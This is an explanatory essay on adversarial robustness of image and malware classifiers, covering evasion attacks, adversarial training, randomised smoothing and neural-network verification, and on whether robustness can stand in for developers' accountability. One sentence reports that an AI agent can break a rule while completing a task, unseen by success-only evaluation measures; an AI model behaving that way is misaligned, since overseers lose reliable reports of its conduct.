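# Adversarial robustness as a proxy for the accountability of machine learning models

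## What adversarial robustness measures and what accountability requires

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The alterations are usually small and leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, an attacker might slightly change the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or add a few harmless keywords to a malicious file. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the model in this way and counting how often it still answers correctly.

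Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. An accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The concept comes from moral philosophy and the study of government.

Researchers and regulators often treat robustness as evidence not only of security but also that a model will rarely fail, that it relies on sensible features of its inputs, and that its developers can answer for its behaviour. It is not obvious why resistance to tiny changes in an input should show that last thing. Whether it does depends on what robustness figures measure and what accountability requires, and computer scientists have been far more precise about what the figures measure.

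### The first attacks

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the current generation of neural networks. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) begins its history of these attacks in 2004, with work showing that a spammer could get an email past a simple spam filter with a limited number of well-chosen changes.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), gave a general method and tried it on a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Objects are hard to remove from a PDF without corrupting it but easy to add, so the experiment allowed only additions. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files, five to ten added keywords were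 almost always enough to get malware past a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Against this classifier, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most weight until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker who did not know the detector's internals and had only 100 sample files with the detector's labels did nearly as well.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the problem in deep networks for recognising images (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). For a correctly classified image x, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. They made the network classify every photograph in a randomly chosen set as an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps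 in an ordinary image file.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, one small network made no errors on its training images. It got every image wrong after perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, computed for that network, but got every image right after random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large. The network was therefore fragile only in particular directions, which an optimiser found every time but random testing would hardly ever find.

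An *adversarial perturbation* is a change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a model to err, and that should not change the correct answer. If the model gets the altered input wrong, that input is an *adversarial example*. Thirteen years on, both persist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, states its result in its title. Convolutional networks have long been standard in image recognition.

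### Threat models and robust accuracy

No model resists every possible change to its input, nor should it. If someone replaces a picture of a panda with a picture of a bus, the output should change. A claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes this as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

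The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. A malware author, for example, benefits only from making a malicious program look harmless. The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* access, where they know the model and all its parameters, to *black-box* access, where they can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

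Most research on images limits the attacker's capabilities with a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change the threat model allows under a stated measure of distance. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance between an image and its altered version is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

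Neither distance matches what people notice particularly well. Sliding a detailed picture one pixel to the left, for example, can make both distances huge. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They defend them because a model that cannot withstand even small ℓ∞ changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too, although a model that can withstand them may still fail against those threats.

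*Clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied a simple attack to a type of digit classifier that was right on about 99% of clean images, and it was wrong on 89.4% of the attacked images.

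Underneath robust accuracy is a more general quantity, the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\,\le\,\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the model, D the distance, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. For each input, the expression takes the highest loss over all altered versions x′ within the budget. It then averages these worst-case losses over the inputs the model is likely to receive. If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the expression equals the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes an error, and true robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

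The maximum makes this quantity both interesting and hard to compute. One can estimate how a model performs under random noise by averaging its results on a few hundred noisy inputs. No similar shortcut gives the maximum over all images within a perturbation budget, and computing it exactly is usually infeasible for large networks.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the maximum can be much worse than the average. It multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses a class according to whether the score is above or below zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the classifier 3,072 inputs. In this example, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

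An attacker who wants to raise the score, and who knows the weights, moves each input up by 0.031 where its weight is positive and down by 0.031 where its weight is negative. Each change adds 0.031 × 0.01, or roughly 0.0003, to the score. That is nothing much by itself, but all 3,072 contributions have the same sign:

$$\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The contributions are as large as before, but about half are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms:

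$$\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

The two altered images are the same ℓ∞ distance from the original, but the chosen perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one typically does. If the original image scored −0.5, the chosen perturbation would be more than enough to flip its class. The random perturbation would flip it only if it moved the score by almost 30 standard deviations.

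This argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who write the shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. They proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Whether this fully explains adversarial examples is disputed, but it led directly to a fast method of attack.

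### Attacks, training and proofs

A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input measures, for each input value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack produced the 89.4% above, at the generous budget of 0.25 per pixel, and the classifier assigned its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, preferred *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step exceeds it. They also ran it from many random starting points.

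Every such attack needs useful gradients. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem early on, in their PDF experiment. Neural networks at first looked much safer than support vector machines, because the networks' output was nearly flat around most malicious files and the search stopped after a few steps. Once they added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, the search continued and found ways to evade the networks. Researchers call it *gradient masking* when a defence disrupts gradients like this but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

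The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to maximise its current error. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average loss on the training data. In adversarial training, the developer lowers the worst-case loss. In each round, the developer perturbs the training images to raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, and its error under the fast attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and the error stayed at 86.2%, about what one would expect given that random changes mostly cancel out. Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent. Under the strongest attacks they tried,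 their networks kept an accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Later work has improved on those 2017 figures but still uses the same basic method.

A robust accuracy of 46% means that certain attacks caused errors on 54% of the images and failed on the rest. A better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think their limit was close to the true value, because when they restarted the attack on individual images from 100,000 random points, the final losses clustered closely with no outliers. They also acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist that their method could not find. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works, and they insist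 on testing with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against the particular defence being tested.

A proof can rule out every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. For the linear classifier, a one-line proof shows that no permitted change can move the score by more than 0.96, so an image that scores 1.2 is safe. Deep networks require much more complex methods, but for some of them researchers can obtain *certified robustness*, a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's output on a given input. The proof applies only to that input, budget and distance measure.

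### What accountability requires

Accountability has no measure comparable to the worst-case loss. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) notes that computer science never clearly defined accountability. Writers on algorithms most often borrow the definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens set out in an article on the governance of the European Union.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum can be a minister, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences can be a fine, a prison sentence or ruinous publicity. They need not follow, but they must be possible,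 because that possibility separates being held to account from giving out information on one's own terms. For the same reason, transparency is not enough. A company that publishes its test results is open, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense unless a particular body can question it about them.

People also use "accountable" to praise organisations that behave openly and responsibly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this *virtue* from the *mechanism* by which an actor answers to a forum. Either can exist without the other. For example, a conscientious developer may answer to nobody.

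A second line of thought starts from blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say who was at fault when it fails. The usual example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate follow-up of accident reports among the causes. It notes that investigators found it hard to blame any single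 person, although many of those involved could have acted differently. Machine learning involves even more people, since a developer may build on a model that another company trained on data collected by a third party.

*Bugs* are the second barrier. Programmers speak of errors as natural hazards for which nobody is to blame. This excuse is more plausible for statistical models, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. But what counts as unavoidable changes over time. Once good tools exist for finding a type of error, failing to use them starts to look like negligence. This is how a *standard of care* develops, which is the conduct expected of competent practitioners and the basis on which others can judge fault.

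The next barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*, where people blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates, who presumably understood computers better than most people, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Engineers can also use mathematics as a scapegoat by citing a guaranteed error rate to excuse the errors that fall within it. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, where companies claim strong property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for it in the licence. Some also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

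The two approaches fit together reasonably well. Nissenbaum's barriers explain why nobody comes forward to answer, and Bovens's definition describes an arrangement that can make someone do so. Cooper and colleagues combine them into four questions that any such arrangement must settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

On either approach, the accountable party is a person or an organisation, never a model. A model cannot justify its conduct to a parliament or suffer from a fine. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is a cause of the death but intended nothing. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms".

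A pedestrian's death in Arizona, an example used in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, shows why the distinction matters. An Uber test car was driving itself when its software failed to correctly identify a woman crossing the road. The safety driver was distracted and braked too late. The chassis manufacturer's emergency braking system was switched off because it interfered with the self-driving functions. Studying the software's error, however thoroughly, would not show whether the driver, Uber or someone else should answer for the death. That depends on who controlled what and who owed whom an explanation. Better measurements of the software would help a court that was already considering those questions, but they could not bring anyone before it.

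### Proxies and how they fail

Anyone who infers accountability from robust accuracy is using a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of one that is harder to measure. This is a respectable practice. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that quantitative social scientists use proxies routinely, because many of the things they study, such as socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly. Researchers have to decide which observable facts reflect the concept and then defend that decision.

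A proxy can fail by measuring the wrong thing. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to stand for the quality of an employee. Even if the payroll records are accurate, an employer who ranks people by them carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the ranking. This is a failure of *measurement validity*, the extent to which an instrument measures what people say it measures. The failure is often partial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcome measures that cover only part of the ability in question, typically the part that is easy to score. Resistance to ℓ∞ changes in test images could well be one such part.

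A proxy can also mislead because it is measured badly. Suppose salary did track quality, but the employer relied on what applicants remembered earning. The figures would mislead even though the proxy was well chosen. Similarly, a developer who tests a model with a weak attack will report a robust accuracy well above the true one, whether or not robust accuracy is a good proxy for accountability.

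*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) compares validity to statistical bias, and reliability, the consistency of a measurement, to variance. The comparison can be misleading for robustness, because a weak attack run ten times will produce about the same inflated score each time, so consistency doesn't show that the score is right.

Researchers can measure a quantity carefully without asking whether it is the right one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) finds this problem in the testing of AI agents, where researchers have treated automatic scores, judges' verdicts and checks of the agent's actions as interchangeable measures of "success" that differ only in accuracy. But an agent can break a rule while completing a task, and a measure that is excellent at detecting completion may miss the broken rule.

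Robustness researchers have worked hard to make their measurements accurate, using standard collections of attacks such as AutoAttack and public rankings such as RobustBench. Stronger attacks bring the reported accuracy closer to the true worst case, and proofs can bound it from below. But no attack can show that the worst case has any bearing on whether a company will answer for its model, which takes a separate argument connecting the two.

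## The view that robustness makes a model answerable

One argument for linking robustness to accountability is that a developer can answer for a model's failures only if somebody knows about them, and ordinary testing is bad at finding rare ones. Deliberate searches find many failures that random testing misses. For some models, a mathematical proof can show that no failures exist within stated limits. On this view, both kinds of result give a regulator or a court specific evidence to raise with the developer.

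### Three reasons to attack a model

Carlini and colleagues give security as one of three reasons for measuring robustness. If people gain from a model's mistakes, some of them will try to cause mistakes. An advertiser would like an ad-blocker to take an advertisement for ordinary content, and someone posting pornography would like a filter to let it through. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the doctored road sign, a popular example in this field, is less convincing, because hardly anyone stands to make money by confusing self-driving cars.

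Another reason to test a model against attacks is to find out how badly it can behave in unpredictable conditions, even if nobody wants to harm the system. The tester plays the attacker because a deliberate attack is a good stand-in for the very bad conditions a model could meet by chance.

The remaining reason is to measure progress towards human ability. By 2019 models had nearly matched or overtaken people at recognising images and playing Go, yet an attacker could often make a model no more accurate than random guessing. Even a badly informed person does much better than that, although some attacks fool people who are short of time. Carlini and colleagues infer that people and models make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Other researchers claim that robust models rely on features people recognise, which would make their decisions easier to explain.

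The reason for a test should shape its design. A developer worried about spammers can assume that the spammers have no direct access to the spam filter, but one who wants to know the worst case for a self-driving car should give the attacker every advantage. For accountability, the most important reason to test is to find the worst case, because that reason applies to every model, including the many that nobody has a motive to attack.

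### One failure in a billion

Suppose that a system fails at random once in a billion uses, and that a tester tries it a million times. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^{6}} \approx 0.001$$

or just under 0.1%, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. Out of a thousand such testers, 999 would see a perfect record and would have no way to tell this system from one that never fails. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a single failure would need about three billion trials.

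The same arithmetic limits what trials without failures can show. A million such trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion inputs a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

An attacker can choose inputs that make a model fail instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Szegedy and colleagues' chosen perturbations defeated a digit classifier that handled random noise perfectly. Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave because of "any unforeseen randomness".

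If no input in a set causes an error, then an input drawn at random from that set cannot cause one either. But this applies to real disturbances only if they fall inside the set that the tester searched and the search was thorough.

The first assumption, about the budget, is usually false for images. Rain on a lens, a knock to the camera or a new brand of scanner will change many pixel values by far more than 8 brightness steps, so a model's resistance to every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is not direct evidence that it can handle them. Even sensor noise with a standard deviation of 8 steps would exceed that budget at about a third of the pixel values. The noise would probably do no harm, since random changes mostly cancel out, but the test does not cover it.

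The second assumption is that the attack would find a weakness if there were one. Without that, a failed attack is not evidence of robustness. Gradient masking can make an attack fail even when the model has many weaknesses, and a one-in-a-billion failure might be an isolated point that gradient-following attacks miss. Testers also attack different images from the ones users later submit, so a model that withstands every attack on 10,000 test photographs may still have weak points around the next photograph.

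Good robust accuracy, under a budget wide enough to include the accidents that matter, is quite strong evidence that a model won't fail by accident. Poor robust accuracy is only weak evidence that it will, because a failure that an attacker can cause may never happen by chance. For the linear classifier in the previous section, a chosen perturbation easily flipped the class, but a random one would practically never do so.

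### Stating what a model should do

Finding failures would help accountability even if developers kept the results to themselves, because they could fix what they found. Cooper and colleagues argue, more interestingly, that testing robustness also helps because developers must first write down how they expect a model to behave. They define robustness broadly, as whether the model behaves as expected under likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions. Once the expectations are written down, people can look for departures from them, ask how to prevent those departures, and correct the ones they find.

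A developer who reports only average accuracy commits to much less than one who also claims robustness. Cooper and colleagues use the hypothetical example of a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. Any error it makes can belong to the expected 6%, so the figure gives no grounds for saying that a particular error should not have happened. Suppose the developer also states that no change of up to two brightness steps will turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A single scan on which that happens is enough to show that the developer was wrong.

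Carlini and colleagues argue that every defence, including those unrelated to security, needs a threat model so that its claims can be falsified. Critics must keep to the threat model too. If developers claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger ℓ2 change does not refute them. This holds even if the attack fits some ℓ∞ budget, although such an attack may well show that the defence is of little practical use. Developer and critic therefore know in advance what would settle a dispute. The critic produces an altered image, and anyone with access to the model can measure the change and check whether the model's answer is right.

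A forum in Bovens's sense needs something of this kind so that it can ask which changes the developer expected the model to withstand, who tested it, which attacks they used, and why the company released it if some of those attacks worked. The forum cannot usefully ask the more general question of whether a model is "safe".

Stated expectations also make standards of care possible, and Cooper and colleagues add that people can use these standards to contest a particular application. Such standards can also remove a developer's excuse, as they could for adversarial examples. Before 2013, a developer whose image classifier failed on an imperceptibly altered photograph could fairly have said that nobody knew this could happen. Researchers have since published the attacks and the standard defence, and a developer can run the simpler attacks in an afternoon, so a forum could now reasonably treat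 the same failure as foreseeable. If adversarial training would have prevented the failure with acceptable drawbacks, it was also avoidable, and a foreseeable, avoidable failure is roughly what people mean by negligence. A bug once considered inevitable can then be the developer's fault, even though the model fails in the same way as before.

Cooper and colleagues offer algorithmic fairness as evidence that such shifts happen. Many computer scientists traced discrimination by models to biased data and developed training methods that are robust to the bias. They could instead have called the discrimination a bug, or attributed it to the nature of machine learning, and settled for some tolerable amount of it. The example shows that a technical community can stop accepting an excuse. It is weaker evidence that measurement caused the change, because researchers were also under heavy pressure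 from journalists, campaigners and the people whom the models had harmed.

Much of this argument would apply to any careful test. A developer who promises equal error rates for men and women has also stated an expectation that others can check. Adversarial robustness adds a promise that no permitted change will cause an error, which a single counterexample can disprove. Disproving a promise about an average requires collecting enough cases, and a person harmed by the model usually has only one.

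The obvious weakness is that the developer normally chooses the expectation. A company can promise robustness only to changes so small that the promise is easy to keep. Cooper and colleagues accept that standards of care alone do not guarantee accountability. They also note that a technical claim of robustness does not settle when a departure from expectations calls for a remedy. Their argument establishes that robustness testing produces material a forum can use, but the testing does not create the forum.

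### A guarantee from random noise

Without a proof, a claim that a model is robust to all permitted changes is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. Such claims are hard to prove directly for large neural networks, but *randomised smoothing* avoids this by building a new classifier that is easier to reason about.

To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the class that comes up most often. If f is the original classifier and g the smoothed one, then

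$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^{2}I)$$

The noise z changes every pixel value independently, by amounts that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot change much. Two earlier teams used this idea to prove guarantees, but these were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large δ can be before the winner of the vote could change, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

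Let A be the class that wins the vote and B the runner-up, and let p_A and p_B be their shares of the noisy copies. Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

The proof makes no assumption about f beyond the two shares, so it has to allow for the worst classifier that would have produced them. Where could such a classifier put class A so that A has a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one? By an argument from the theory of statistical tests, the answer is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share p_A of the original cloud, this boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image in the direction of the attack. An attack of length ‖δ‖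 moves the centre of the cloud that much closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to no less than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A is certain to stay ahead as long as the first quantity is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, one can compare the expressions inside the brackets and solve for the length of the attack. No perturbation shorter than R can change the winner, where

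$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3, A keeps at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64, the guaranteed share drops to 50%, so A is no longer guaranteed to win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because any attack beyond R would work against some classifier with the same two shares.

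With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.64 would let an attacker change a single value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly, the same distance allows a change of about 3 steps in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step in each of the 150,528 values of a typical image from ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. This is why smoothing suits ℓ2 budgets much better than ℓ∞ ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which presents a faster version of the method, attributes the small ℓ∞ radii to theoretical limits, not to faults that better engineering could fix.

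Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it covers networks of any size or design. The drawback is that nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the true radius.

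The method's chance of error can be made small enough for the problem of one failure in a billion with only a small loss in the radius it can certify. If all 100,000 copies agree, the largest certifiable radius falls from about 3.8σ at an error chance of one in a thousand to about 3.5σ at one in a billion.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. This share, the *certified accuracy*, counts only images that the smoothed classifier also labels correctly. Later researchers improved the figures by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned copies still differed from real photographs and trained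 the classifier on the worst of them. They reached 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at a radius of 1, but they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so each figure could easily be off by several points. Diffusion models are also slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based ones, which still have the best ImageNet results.

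### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing gives a guarantee for a voting procedure built around a network. Other methods examine the network itself. The most demanding of these are *complete* verifiers. Given a network, an image and a limit on how much the image may change, a complete verifier either proves that no permitted change alters the output or finds one that does.

Most of the networks in this research consist of simple units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit's state (positive or zero) is known, the network reduces to a linear function, and the short proof for linear classifiers in the previous section applies. But a perturbation may switch some units to the other state. With 50 such units there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Clever methods can skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, which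 means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

An *incomplete* verifier saves time by calculating a range of outputs that is certain to contain every real one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose that two units each copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method records only that both copies lie between 0 and 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess width can grow over many layers. If the correct class scores highest for every combination of outputs in the final ranges, the verifier has proved that the network is robust. Otherwise, it cannot determine whether the network is robust.

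Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the best current verifiers combine the two approaches. These verifiers first calculate rough ranges. If the ranges are inconclusive, the verifiers pick an undecided unit, treat its two states as separate cases, and calculate tighter ranges for each. They drop every case that the ranges settle and keep splitting the others until none are left or time runs out.

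Another method limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If the output can never move more than K times as far as the input, then a score of s cannot change sign under any perturbation shorter than s/K. For ordinary networks, the best available K is so large that the guarantee is useless. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) design every layer so that K stays at 1. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters this way, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. Their certificates cover only ℓ2 changes, but they do not rely on sampling, so sampling error cannot make them wrong.

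Developers usually have to train a network specifically so that its robustness can be proved. Melis and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The first network, trained adversarially, had a clean accuracy of 88.7% and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of the test images. Yet their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. They trained the second network partly to imitate the first and partly to keep its interval ranges narrow. It had a clean accuracy of 79.2%, withstood the attacks on 68.4% of the images, and had a certified accuracy of 65.1%.

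The second network is worse on every measure that does not involve proof, but its developer knows more precisely how robust it is. Its true robust accuracy on those images must lie between 65.1% and 68.4%, because proofs set the lower bound and attacks set the upper. For the first network, the only known limit is an upper bound of 72.4%. A forum that wanted a dependable answer might well prefer the second network.

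The table gives some of the highest recent certified accuracies. The ImageNet rows come from smoothing, and the others from verifying the network itself.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | VNN-COMP 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | SortNet, in Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | VNN-COMP 2026 |
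| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 79% | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The ImageNet figures, which look by far the best, are for very small changes to the image. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a whole ImageNet photograph changes each colour value of each pixel by only a third of a brightness step. Under the most common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, even SortNet, a specialised design that does particularly well at that budget, has proofs of robustness for only two images in five.

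### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on the same problems each year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and the properties to prove became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, which ended in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools attempted a main set of 3,373 problems on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

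Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then tries some quick bounds. It settled 1,551 problems, nearly half, but it also gave 14 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Both results bear on the standard of care. A developer of a small network has little excuse for not checking its robustness if one person can check much of what the best tools check and an AI agent can help build a leading verifier in two months.

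Many of the problems also resemble the expectations that Cooper and colleagues want developers to state. One set concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Another, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs. A third concerns small classifiers that sort sentences for chatbots, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers point to European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose the answer. In cases like these, an engineer or a lawyer could argue about the property to be proved.

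Most of the networks behind the 94% figure are small, and the problem-setters often simplified them to make verification possible. The vision transformers, a modern type of image classifier, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel. Many language models in everyday use are thousands of times larger.

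Verifiers can run out of time even on small images. Kaulen trained six networks for provable robustness and ran the winning verifier on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks, and on 14% for the worst network. Widening that network had raised its clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%. At least part of that drop must come from the verifier's limits, because the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts.

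### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate establishes that a particular model gives the same output for every change to a particular input within a set budget, but not that the output is right. In a test, the examiner knows the correct label and counts only correct answers, but nobody knows the label when the model is in use. A certificate can therefore cover a scan of a malignant tumour that the model classifies as benign.

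Certified accuracy also proves nothing about the next input. A certified accuracy of 66% means that a verifier found proofs for 66% of a set of test images, and it supports an estimate for new images only if they come from the same source. A company could in principle use smoothing to certify each input as it arrives, but Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph, which would be far too slow for a car.

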